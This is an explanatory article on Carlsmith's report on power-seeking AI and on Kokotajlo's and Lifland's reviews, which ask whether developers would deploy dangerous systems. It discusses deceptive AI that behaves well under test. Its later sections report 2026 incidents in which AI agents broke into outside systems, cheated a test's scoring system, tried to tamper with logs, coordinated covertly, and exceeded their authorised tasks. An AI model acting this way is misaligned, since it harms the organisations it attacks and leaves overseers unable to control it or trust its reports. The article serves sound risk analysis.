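# Kokotajlo's and Lifland's reviews of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI: would developers deploy despite the danger?

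## Carlsmith's report and why he expected developers to hold back (April 2021)

In April 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, that there was about a 5% chance of AI systems beyond human control causing an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or in some other way. Carlsmith then worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that funds work on such risks. Two reviewers of the report gave much higher estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, put the chance at 65%, and the forecaster Eli Lifland put it at 30%. They differed from Carlsmith partly over how developers would behave. Carlsmith gave real weight to the possibility that companies and governments would hold back systems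 that looked unsafe, or would change course after early accidents. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was less likely.

### The systems and the failure in question

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, meaning AI that is advanced, planning and strategically aware. An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. A planning system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. A system is strategically aware if that model is good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in this sense but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game. Several modules that each handle part of a chief executive's planning could together count as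 an APS system.

Carlsmith calls a system's behaviour misaligned when its designers did not intend it and it arises from a problem with the system's objectives. An employee who steals from the firm is closer to what he means than a trading program that loses money because it misjudges a share price, which is only incompetent. Most misaligned behaviour would not threaten humanity. For example, a program that runs an electricity grid and supplies only one of two towns in certain storms does harm, but it does not try to keep its position. The danger begins when such a program breaks into other computers to do its job better, or resists being shut down. Carlsmith thinks a capable planner with faulty objectives would tend to do such things, since money, computing power and continued existence help with almost any objective.

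A system is PS-misaligned (PS for power-seeking) if it is disposed to seek power in this unintended way. Carlsmith then adds a qualifier, "practically", and the question of deployment depends on it. A fully PS-aligned system would not seek power in unintended ways on any physically possible input, while a practically PS-aligned system only has to avoid doing so on the inputs it actually receives. The same software might therefore be practically aligned in a sealed laboratory and practically misaligned on the open internet, so developers can improve safety either by changing the system or by restricting where and how they use it.

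### Six premises and a product

Carlsmith breaks the path to catastrophe into six premises. He gives each one a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. His 40% for alignment difficulty is therefore the probability that safe APS systems would be much harder to make, assuming that people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so.

| Premise | In plain words | Probability | Running product |
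|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned than to build practically PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
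| 5. Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was unsure of the result. He would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that do not fit the premises exactly, and when he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. (By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%.) He also worried that the method could produce too low an estimate, because someone who splits a claim into many steps may hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He did not think this did much to remove the bias, because he was used to thinking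 in terms of the original six premises.

The table has no line for the probability that developers deploy a dangerous system. That judgement is spread over premises 2 to 4, which can be called the "deployment premises". Carlsmith mentions deployment when he introduces the incentives premise, but when he assigns the 80% he speaks only of incentives to build. He also uses "incentives" broadly, so that if people want tables and the cheapest tables to make are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables, whatever the buyers would prefer. His 20% of doubt comes mainly from the possibility that specialised or modular software could do the valuable work without being an APS system, and little of it comes from expecting developers to be cautious.

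The alignment difficulty premise compares how hard it is to build aligned and misaligned systems, but it also depends on a judgement about people. It counts a misaligned system only if it is "superficially attractive to deploy", meaning that it looks good enough to whoever makes the decision, whatever its hidden faults. The more careful the decision-makers are, the fewer misaligned systems will pass, and the less likely the premise is to hold. The later question of high-impact failures is whether, if such systems are easier to build than aligned ones, some will be deployed and do enormous damage. The threshold is $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

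### What pushes developers to deploy

Carlsmith's chapter on deployment starts by presuming that developers will not be reckless. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, he expects that airports would be empty, not that planes would crash every day. In a March 2022 talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he gave the example of a cleaning robot that kills its owner's cat. He expected the maker to notice the problem before launch or recall the product soon after. He therefore worries less about systems that misbehave openly than about systems that behave well enough to sell.

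Carlsmith models the decision to deploy as depending on what decision-makers believe about a system's alignment and what they stand to gain or lose if they are right or wrong. Profit, national power, prestige, cures for diseases and the wish to beat a rival all encourage deployment. Some of these gains do not require the system to be safe. A company can make money in the short term from a system that will seek power later, and can tell itself that any failure will be small enough to contain. Neel Nanda, another reviewer, thought this framework put too much emphasis on rational weighing of gains and losses and too little on bias.

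Carlsmith considers a few pressures especially important. A developer who takes a risk keeps the profit while the rest of the world bears most of the danger, as with carbon emissions. He concedes that the parallel is imperfect, since a large enough AI failure would also hurt the people who caused it, perhaps at once. But a single release may add very little to the total risk, and many small additions accumulate. Competition makes this worse, because time spent on alignment is time not spent on capability. A developer that would have tested for longer with a secure lead may stop early when a rival is close, which gives the rival the same reason to hurry. Carlsmith does not regard this spiral as inevitable. He notes that drug companies also compete to be first without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability have kept minimum safety standards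 high enough.

The number of developers matters separately from how hard they compete. Once one developer can build APS systems, more will be able to over time unless someone actively prevents it, and they will differ in judgement and scruple. Ben Garfinkel, a reviewer far more optimistic than Carlsmith, restated the point in his answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, writing that as more groups decide independently, the odds rise that one of them misjudges the danger or has extreme preferences. Carlsmith accepted this summary as basically what he meant. He also thought that developers who spend less on alignment may increase their systems' capabilities faster, but he expected responsible developers to have some advantage in talent and resources.

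Carlsmith uses a thought experiment about genetically engineered chimpanzees to explain how usefulness itself creates pressure to deploy a dangerous system. The chimpanzees are cleverer than humans and live in a laboratory, where they will design vaccines, clean energy technology and winning military strategies in return for food and entertainment. When the next pandemic arrives, the pressure to use them is enormous, even though everyone knows they would take power for themselves if a good opportunity came up. A politician or general who refuses their help may lose to one who accepts it. Garfinkel's own probabilities for the report's premises multiplied out to only 0.4%, but he wrote that its reasons why people might knowingly use misaligned systems changed his mind more than anything else in the report.

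Deception also makes developers more likely to deploy a dangerous system, because it makes test results less reliable. An APS system with long-term objectives would achieve them better if it had real influence in the world, so it would have reason to behave well in tests and appear aligned. Passing a test would then show that the system knows what its testers want, but would be weaker evidence of how it will behave after release.

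### Why he still expected restraint

Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty a probability of only 40%, an estimate that includes much of the restraint he expected from developers. Systems of doubtful alignment would be less attractive to deploy because deployers would face regulation, legal liability, public backlash, economic loss and, in the worst cases, danger to their own lives. Ordinary testing would expose many faults before release unless the system was successfully deceiving its testers. He thought such deception was possible, and predictable in some cases, but that it required fairly specific conditions: the system has to care about being in use later, gain enough from it, and escape detection by people who are looking for this deception. He also found it plausible that training hard against any visible power-seeking would help a great deal.

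Carlsmith also counts on restraint in his estimate for high-impact failures. Assuming that misaligned but tempting systems would be easier to build than aligned ones, he put the chance of a trillion-dollar failure at 65%, mainly because many developers, some less cautious than others, could cause one and because he was pessimistic about international coordination. He left 35% for no such failure because the systems' abilities might be limited, everyone would have strong incentives to avoid so large a mistake, and people might already have learned from smaller failures. Regulation and market pressure therefore lower his overall risk estimate twice. They keep unsafe systems from looking attractive, and they help prevent bad outcomes from the systems that still do, so this need not be double counting. A reader who doubts their effect has grounds to raise two of the six numbers together.

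Carlsmith's evidence for these forces is historical analogy, but in most of his examples caution followed visible harm. He cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders, but Boeing had already put the aircraft into service. He also cites nuclear accidents, which led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. His best example of restraint in advance is human cloning, which societies have avoided mainly on ethical grounds, though avoiding it put nobody at a military or commercial disadvantage.

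This is why Carlsmith's argument relies so heavily on warning shots, which are visible but limited AI failures that could prompt people to act before a larger one. Examples include a system lying to its developers or breaking out of a test environment. Carlsmith expected "a good number" of warning shots before any really high-impact failure, and thought that serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or even bans on whole classes of system. He did not think this would be enough by itself. Developers who penalise a system for lying may only teach it to tell lies that they cannot detect. More capable systems will make fewer visible mistakes whether or not they are safer. And some developers will continue despite the warnings. He points to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus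 by the 1980s, yet emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote.

Carlsmith was even more doubtful when a reviewer relied more on warnings than he did. In his own *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) imagined that a rogue system would cause a frightening incident and be shut down, and that a moratorium would follow while other AI systems helped solve alignment. Carlsmith replied that a global moratorium on such a profitable industry was a lot to ask. He added that few systems might be dangerous enough to provoke one and yet too weak to succeed in taking power. In the 2022 talk he said he did not expect the world to be taken by surprise. He described as worrying and "reasonably mainline" a scenario in which people understand the danger quite well and carry on anyway. His 5% estimate therefore reflects a belief that several imperfect checks would together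 stop most of the paths to disaster, not a forecast that developers would behave responsibly as a matter of course.

### How the reviews came about

The report was part of an Open Philanthropy project called Worldview Investigations, but Carlsmith's post announcing it, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, presents the views as his own and not the institution's. Open Philanthropy then solicited reviews, using a questionnaire to ask each reviewer for comments on the argument and a rough probability for each premise. According to the instructions, giving an event a probability below 10% means that you would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on a chosen face than win $10,000 if the event happens.

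Carlsmith published the reviews, including Kokotajlo's, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* on 16 December 2021, with his replies in blue. Lifland posted his review on 30 September 2022, and Carlsmith added it to the collection on 14 October. Twelve reviews are now public, two of them anonymous. An academic economist wrote another but declined to release it.

The reviewers were not a representative sample of experts. When a reader of the LessWrong copy of the post asked why so few of them were mainstream machine-learning researchers, Carlsmith answered that Open Philanthropy had approached some people because it expected them to have well-developed disagreements with the report, in either direction. Others, he said, were thoughtful readers from different backgrounds or came through a note to the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. The spread of their totals, from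 well under 1% to more than 77%, therefore partly reflects whom Open Philanthropy asked, and the high figures from Kokotajlo and Lifland should be judged by the reasons behind them.

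## Kokotajlo's argument from short timelines and missing warnings (2021)

Kokotajlo first disagreed with the report in 2021, before Carlsmith published the reviews, in comments on the post announcing the draft. He liked the concept of APS systems and thought the report made a good "conservative" (meaning optimistic) case for worrying about AI. But he did not think the report's 5% estimate could be right. He argued that if APS systems arrived early, most of the forces that Carlsmith expected to restrain developers would not have time to take effect.

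### The 2035 calculation

Kokotajlo offered what he called a sanity check. If there is a probability X that someone builds APS systems by 2035, and about a 50% chance of existential catastrophe if they do, then the chance of catastrophe from these early systems is at least half of X. Kokotajlo put X at 60%, which gives 30%. He thought any X below 30% was unreasonable, but he expected Carlsmith to accept at least 10%. Even that gives a 5% chance of catastrophe from systems built by 2035, which equals Carlsmith's total estimate for the period to 2070.

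If 10 points of Carlsmith's 65% for timelines fall before 2035 and carry a 50% risk, the other 55 points can carry a risk of only about a quarter of 1% without pushing the total above his estimate of 5.1%. It is hard to see why the danger would drop so sharply in 2035. But if early systems carry a 20% risk, later ones can carry nearly 6% with the same total. Carlsmith could therefore agree that early arrival is much more dangerous than late arrival without changing his estimate. The check depends on the 50% figure, which Kokotajlo had to defend separately.

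### Why early arrival would weaken restraint

Carlsmith's probabilities for alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment multiply to about 10%. Kokotajlo read this as 90% confidence that, if the problem was real, people would solve it and apply the solution in time. He found that hard to believe, because the world often fails to solve problems that are obvious, kill people every day and have known solutions. The alignment problem is disputed and complex, it has no known solution, and he expected it to kill no one until it was too late or nearly so.

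Kokotajlo read Carlsmith as relying on a series of safeguards, including alert testers and developers made cautious by warning shots, and thought it implausible that these would hold if everything happened by 2035. He conceded that an AI that arrives early is no more likely to deceive people or to want power over them, but he thought early arrival would affect how much power the AI can take and how prepared people are.

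If APS systems arrive early, there is less time for warning shots and for prestigious people to start taking the risk seriously. Kokotajlo expected fewer warning shots, and added "I would argue zero". He also expected takeoff to be fast in this case, because if modest growth in computing power is enough to reach APS systems soon, a little more growth should soon produce much stronger ones. Policymakers would then have less time to react, and the people overseeing the systems would have less time to study them. He also expected institutions to be no more competent than they were in 2021, and pointed to their handling of Covid.

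Even if warnings came, Kokotajlo expected people to patch over the visible problems and perhaps delay disaster for a while. He predicted that AI risk would become a partisan issue, that many misguided people would try to influence those in power, and that good policies would be hard to identify and harder to carry out.

Kokotajlo and Carlsmith may also have meant different things by a warning shot. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (2020), Kokotajlo counts an event as a warning shot only if it changes the outlook of a substantial fraction of the relevant actors, such as governments and AI researchers. Carlsmith's examples count whether or not anyone changes course, so an accident that everyone ignores would be a warning shot in his sense but not in Kokotajlo's.

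### The comparison with nuclear war

Kokotajlo also argued that Carlsmith's reasoning would have given too low a risk for other technologies. Someone could have argued in the same way that nations would not build enough nuclear weapons to cause a nuclear winter, that early accidents would frighten them into building safe systems, and that leaders would de-escalate if a bomb went off. This would suggest a risk of about 10% or less. Kokotajlo thought the true risk had been higher and that humanity had been lucky. He cited the record of close calls and the "anthropic shadow", the bias that arises because only survivors can count past disasters.

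Kokotajlo thought preventing nuclear war was the easier task. People readily accept that nuclear weapons are dangerous and need redundant safeguards. It is much harder to persuade them that the latest version of a popular and profitable AI product should not be deployed, or even built. Engineers also know how to add safeguards to a weapon, but they do not know how to align an APS system. He admitted that nuclear winter was only the first example that came to mind and said he could probably find stronger ones.

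Carlsmith answered that his case was less general than this. It relied partly on the possibility that alignment would not be very hard, which has no counterpart in the nuclear version. He was also unsure how likely nuclear winter had been, since a large war might not have put enough smoke into the stratosphere. Even a nuclear winter might not have led to permanent disempowerment or extinction, a step that mattered to his estimate for AI. He added that mutually assured destruction is unusually dangerous, and that weapons, unlike most AI systems, exist to destroy things. But he conceded that the history of nuclear weapons, climate change and accidents in high-security biological laboratories was relevant. He thought this history suggests that the chance of people deploying a technology that risks global catastrophe, and continuing after significant evidence of the danger, "can't be that low".

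The comparison is little help in estimating probabilities, because nobody knows how likely nuclear winter was. Kokotajlo's point about persuasion is stronger, because Carlsmith's best historical examples of restraint, including human cloning, involve technologies that few people were already using and paying for.

### Carlsmith's reply on timelines and warnings

Carlsmith did not think that feasible APS systems by 2035 would clearly make catastrophe at least 50% likely, and he did not find his own 10% estimate obviously overconfident. He suspected that he and Kokotajlo had different ideas of what solving the alignment problem would take. He considered practical PS-alignment enough, and he thought it plausible that achieving it would not be very hard by the time anyone could build APS systems.

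He was also less convinced than Kokotajlo that misaligned systems would be attractive to deploy, whether through successful deception or for other reasons. On takeoff, he separated two claims that Kokotajlo had combined. Scaling up might be enough to make some APS systems feasible by 2035, but it would not follow that a little more scaling would produce systems far better than humans at almost any task, including tasks that take a long time or offer little data to learn from. He also had more faith in present-day humanity's ability to prevent a failure large enough to disempower nearly everyone. He accepted Covid as an instructive counterexample, but guessed that warning shots would come "both before or after 2035", even if APS systems arrived early.

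Neither man had direct evidence for these claims, but each made a prediction that later events could test. Kokotajlo predicted few or no warnings and a poor response to any that came, while Carlsmith predicted warnings that would help.

### The formal review and the dispute over computing power

In the summary that Carlsmith published with the reviews, on which this account of Kokotajlo's formal review relies, the main objections closely match the comments. Kokotajlo's median date for APS systems was 2030. Much of Carlsmith's optimism, he argued, depended on warning shots or was correlated with them, and there were many ways for suitable ones not to arrive. He also doubted that civilisation would respond adequately, and he thought disempowerment very likely once high-impact failures had begun. (He gave separate probabilities for all six premises and raised the multiple-stage fallacy as well.)

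The correlation matters because warnings, like regulation and market pressure, lower more than one of Carlsmith's probabilities. Without warnings, several of those probabilities should rise together.

Competition between developers does not appear in the comments or in Carlsmith's summary. Kokotajlo raised it later, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He said that AI companies were leaving out security measures, such as preventing research teams from talking to each other, because these measures would make them fall behind rivals.

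Beneath the published reviews, Kokotajlo and Carlsmith debated why their timelines differed. Kokotajlo had written an essay imagining AI systems trained with a trillion times (twelve orders of magnitude) more computing power than those of about 2020. He argued that anyone who gave an 80% chance that this would be enough for transformative AI should give at least a 40% chance that six orders of magnitude would be enough. A much lower figure would mean claiming to know that the threshold lay in the upper half of the range, even though the systems imagined at both ends were unfamiliar.

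Carlsmith at first thought this required spreading the probability evenly over all twelve steps, and he objected. After Kokotajlo drew some graphs, he accepted something close to it for someone who started at 80%. Carlsmith himself started lower, giving 65% to twelve orders of magnitude and 25% to six. That corresponded to about a 20% chance of APS systems by 2030, compared with Kokotajlo's 50%. Kokotajlo thought the difference was too small to affect what anyone should do. Carlsmith disagreed, especially if early arrival was as dangerous as Kokotajlo believed. In Kokotajlo's sanity check, Carlsmith's 20% by 2030 gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, twice the total Carlsmith published.

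Kokotajlo and Carlsmith agreed that language models would probably keep improving with scale for at least a few more orders of magnitude, but disagreed about what this would produce. Kokotajlo thought that straight-line extrapolation already gave impressive results, and that larger models would keep gaining abilities that the trend lines did not show, as the GPT models had when they learned new tasks from a few examples. Carlsmith pointed to DeepMind's finding, in a paper on its language model Gopher, that scale helped less with mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense. He thought a model might become superhuman at multiple-choice tests without becoming an APS system.

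Mathematics did not remain a weak point. In October 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves posed in 1991. This favours Kokotajlo's expectation that the gap would close within the decade, but it does not show that scale alone was enough, because developers had by then also changed how they train models.

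### The timelines in 2026

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later for a time and then earlier again. When he and others published the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), they considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians were later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. His timelines had shortened slightly more by August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

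The largest change came in November, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI's contribution alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model was the most aggressive, and even it had put the chance of so large an effect by that date below 4%. All the authors, including Kokotajlo, now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. With such a system, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work without AI.

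Kokotajlo repeated the forecast more cautiously later that month in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). He called full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027". Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher in the same discussion, gave 2040 as his median for full automation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

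These milestones are more demanding than Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, which the strongest models of late 2026 largely meet. These models solve research problems that had defeated leading mathematicians, and they plan and carry out attacks on computer networks over several days. Their strategic awareness is harder to establish. They can explain in detail what control over money or computers would let someone do, but it is less clear how often that knowledge guides their own plans. Kokotajlo's view on timing looks more accurate, although Carlsmith did give a 20% chance of APS systems by 2030.

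Such systems arrived early, which settles most of the argument over X, but the 50% is still in dispute. The evidence on takeoff is incomplete. A doubling in the pace of research is the kind of acceleration Kokotajlo feared, but it has not yet taken AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it at every task, and people have had time to observe dangerous behaviour in the meantime.

### The warnings of 2026 and the response

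In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), as reposted by beSpacific. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) reported under the same title that the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

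Other developers had similar incidents. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. In September Anthropic assessed these cases and a fourth, and judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies.

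Breaking out of a test environment is one of Carlsmith's examples of a warning shot. Carlsmith correctly predicted that warnings would come even before 2035, and Kokotajlo's guess of zero warnings was wrong unless he meant only warnings that change minds. The damage was far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's premise about high-impact failures, so these were the limited early accidents that Carlsmith had hoped for.

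But Anthropic's first search, which covered 141,000 transcripts, overlooked the fourth incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. The oversight gives some support to Kokotajlo's view that there are many ways not to get a suitable warning, because a failure nobody notices cannot make anyone more careful.

Anthropic responded by giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. OpenAI went further with one model. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.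 This is strong evidence for Carlsmith, since ordinary testing exposed a fault before release and led a company in a competitive market to give up a planned product.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The release also fits Carlsmith's account if the company removed the tendency to deceive, because then the warning worked. But if it removed only the signs that its tests could detect, Kokotajlo was right to expect people to patch over problems and carry on. A better test score alone cannot show which happened, since Carlsmith had warned that penalising lies may teach a system to lie better.

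The incidents also show a problem with treating release as the decisive moment. One reader of the 2021 reviews objected that a dangerous system could do harm during testing, because programmers run software hundreds of times before they deploy it, often on machines with weak security. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal OpenAI systems under test.

Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Their reluctance supports Carlsmith's view that visible danger makes a system less attractive to deploy, but the companies had built the models anyway and were still using them internally. Some employees wanted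 training to stop. Others were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

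## Lifland's argument that every capable developer must hold back (2022)

When Eli Lifland reviewed Carlsmith's report in September 2022, he belonged to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters who met weekly to compare predictions. He took up the report to test whether he was suited to working on AI risk. He later told Ozzie Gooen, in the interview *Eli Lifland on Navigating the AI Alignment Landscape*, that he and a fellow forecaster discussed it three or four times a week for about six weeks and then went through the earlier reviews. He found Kokotajlo's among the three most helpful, so the two men's high estimates are not fully independent.

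Kokotajlo mainly worried that people would have too little time to prepare. Lifland's main complaint would apply even if they had plenty of time, because he thought safety depends on holding back by every developer that can build a dangerous system, including future developers.

### Win conditions

Lifland thought Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem would lead people to underestimate the risk. A reader working through the six premises toward catastrophe tends to picture a particular AI system, or set of systems, and ask how likely it is to disempower humanity. Lifland wanted readers to ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which no actor will deploy a system that would do this. He accepted that Carlsmith's framing "should technically be fine", since a perfectly careful forecaster would get consistent answers either way, but he thought it made the number of actors very hard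 to take into account intuitively.

He explained the alternative by comparing it to strategy board games. Players often aim for what he called "win conditions", positions that make them confident of winning before the game is over, such as having a set of cards that will keep earning points. The final goal he described for AI is a world in which aligned APS systems are doing a great deal of good and there is essentially no chance that anyone will disrupt this by creating misaligned ones.

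Lifland also gave an example of an intermediate win condition, worked out partly in conversation with Carlsmith. In this scenario, the major developers agree to slow down, and aligned systems that fall short of APS watch for dangerous APS systems and stop them from emerging. Researchers do a great deal of work on alignment, with help from these weaker systems or from whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). The policing matters because an agreement among the major developers does not bind anyone else. A company with excellent safety methods has not reached a win condition if a rival can release a dangerous system the following year.

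Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had made a related criticism in his own review. He thought that many things must go right for humanity to survive, whereas Carlsmith's structure suggests that many things must go wrong for humanity not to survive. Lifland added that if new developers are hard to stop, some of the premises may deserve very high probabilities, which people tend to avoid assigning. He suggested that forecasters keep Carlsmith's method but also make an estimate based on win conditions, the things that must go right, and then reconcile the two.

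Carlsmith replied that the probability of a nearly ideal future was too broad a question, because he would have had to consider people misusing aligned AI, dangers unrelated to AI, and mediocre futures without an obvious catastrophe. But he agreed that it was important to ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity, and that he could have stressed more in the report that such a state is necessary.

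Lifland accepted that dangers unrelated to AI were outside the report's scope. He answered that one can ask which states of the world are stable enough to prevent catastrophe without asking whether they are close to ideal. For instance, a world that permanently banned advanced AI might be stable enough while giving up most of AI's potential benefits.

By the end of the exchange, Lifland and Carlsmith disagreed mainly about how much weight to give the number of actors. It was already one of Carlsmith's main reasons for putting the probability of high-impact failures at 65%. Lifland's complaint therefore changes the estimate only if Carlsmith gave the number of actors too little weight.

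### How the risk grows with the number of developers

Neither man calculated the size of the effect, but an example with made-up figures, not taken from Lifland's review, can illustrate it. If ten developers can build APS systems and each independently has a 10% chance of making a disastrous deployment, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To bring this down to 10%, each developer would have to reduce its chance to about 1%.

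The result depends heavily on the developers' choices being independent. If their choices are perfectly correlated, so that either all ten make the mistake or none does, the chance stays at 10%. Real developers' choices are probably partly correlated, because they face the same technical problem. Suppose alignment has an even chance of being easy, in which case nobody deploys a dangerous system. If it is hard, each developer independently has a 20% chance of deploying one. Each developer's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance of at least one disaster is 45%.

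| Illustrative assumptions | Chance of at least one disastrous deployment |
|---|---|
| Ten developers, 10% each, independent | 65% |
| Ten developers, 10% each on average, with an even chance that alignment is easy for all | 45% |
| Four developers, 10% each, independent | 34% |
| Ten developers, 10% each, perfectly correlated | 10% |

The risk also accumulates over time, because developers repeatedly decide whether to deploy. If four developers each have a 2% chance of disaster per year, the chance of at least one disaster within ten years is about 55%. If the world reaches a win condition after three years and the danger ends, the chance falls to about 22%. Careful behaviour that must continue indefinitely therefore gives much less protection than it seems to in any one year, which is a good reason to ask about stable states.

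Shared safety methods would lower the total if they work and every developer adopts them, but a hidden flaw in a shared method could affect all of them. Competition can raise the total by making each developer more likely to make a mistake. A selection effect can also raise it. Carlsmith compared this effect to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The first developer to deploy a doubtful system is likely to be one that underestimates the danger.

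A disastrous deployment need not become an existential catastrophe if others can contain it. Aschenbrenner, the reviewer who had imagined a moratorium after a frightening incident, expected a world with many powerful actors to be good at containing such failures. Carlsmith answered that having many advanced actors was not enough, because humans and the tools they control also have to remain competitive with the misaligned systems. They might do so by building aligned APS systems of their own, but otherwise they would need another advantage, such as strong cybersecurity, control over computing power or existing military forces. A large number of developers is therefore less worrying if the first capable ones are careful and far enough ahead to prepare defences.

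### Systems that do not look attractive to deploy

Lifland also objected that the six premises leave out some routes to disaster, including cases in which a system comes into use even though it is not even superficially attractive to deploy. The alignment difficulty premise covers only attractive systems, so the product of the six premises' probabilities excludes takeovers by any other kind. That product is therefore a lower bound on the total risk from power-seeking AI.

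How much this leaves out depends on what "attractive" means. A reckless developer that knowingly releases a dangerous system presumably finds it attractive, so Carlsmith's wording may already cover that case. The wording most clearly omits accidents, such as "unintentional deployment", Carlsmith's term for a system breaking out of its training environment and gaining influence nobody meant to give it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also reached outside systems during a test.

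Carlsmith's estimates imply about a 31% chance that people will be able to build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so, but that the alignment difficulty premise is false. If 5% of those futures ended in catastrophe because a system got out, his total would rise by about 1.6 percentage points, from 5.1% to 6.7%. The 5% is arbitrary, but the increase is close to the point or two that Carlsmith said he would add for disasters that do not fit the premises.

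Lifland gave 30% for the six steps and about 35–40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI. The difference of 5 to 10 points includes deliberate misuse of AI as well as the omitted deployments. He later told Gooen that he might give 35% or 40% to misalignment alone. He also said that the final number is often not very valuable, and that the report was useful mainly because other people could build on its arguments.

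### Whether few developers could build such systems

One of the two anonymous reviewers, a software engineer on an AI research team, thought Carlsmith's comparison with climate change was misleading because far more actors can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. This reviewer gave an 80% chance that alignment is difficult but only a 10% chance of high-impact failures, partly because they were optimistic that warning shots and feedback would prevent such failures.

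The objection has force because almost everyone on Earth contributes to emissions, while a handful of companies can be watched, regulated and brought into negotiations with one another. But the problem remains even with few developers. In the illustration, if each of four developers has a 10% chance of failing to hold back, there is still a 34% chance that at least one will fail. Carlsmith also expected the number of developers to grow.

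In late 2026 only a few developers were at the frontier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in October on an index of general capability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 each (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place that month on a separate index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google was closer to the frontier on that index than at any time since February.

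Other developers were close behind. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, listed models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta among those that Kimi had overtaken. Amazon and the Chinese company Z.ai, whose models are discussed below, bring the total to nine developers, five American and four Chinese. That is close to the ten in the illustration, though nothing suggests that each has a 10% chance of disaster.

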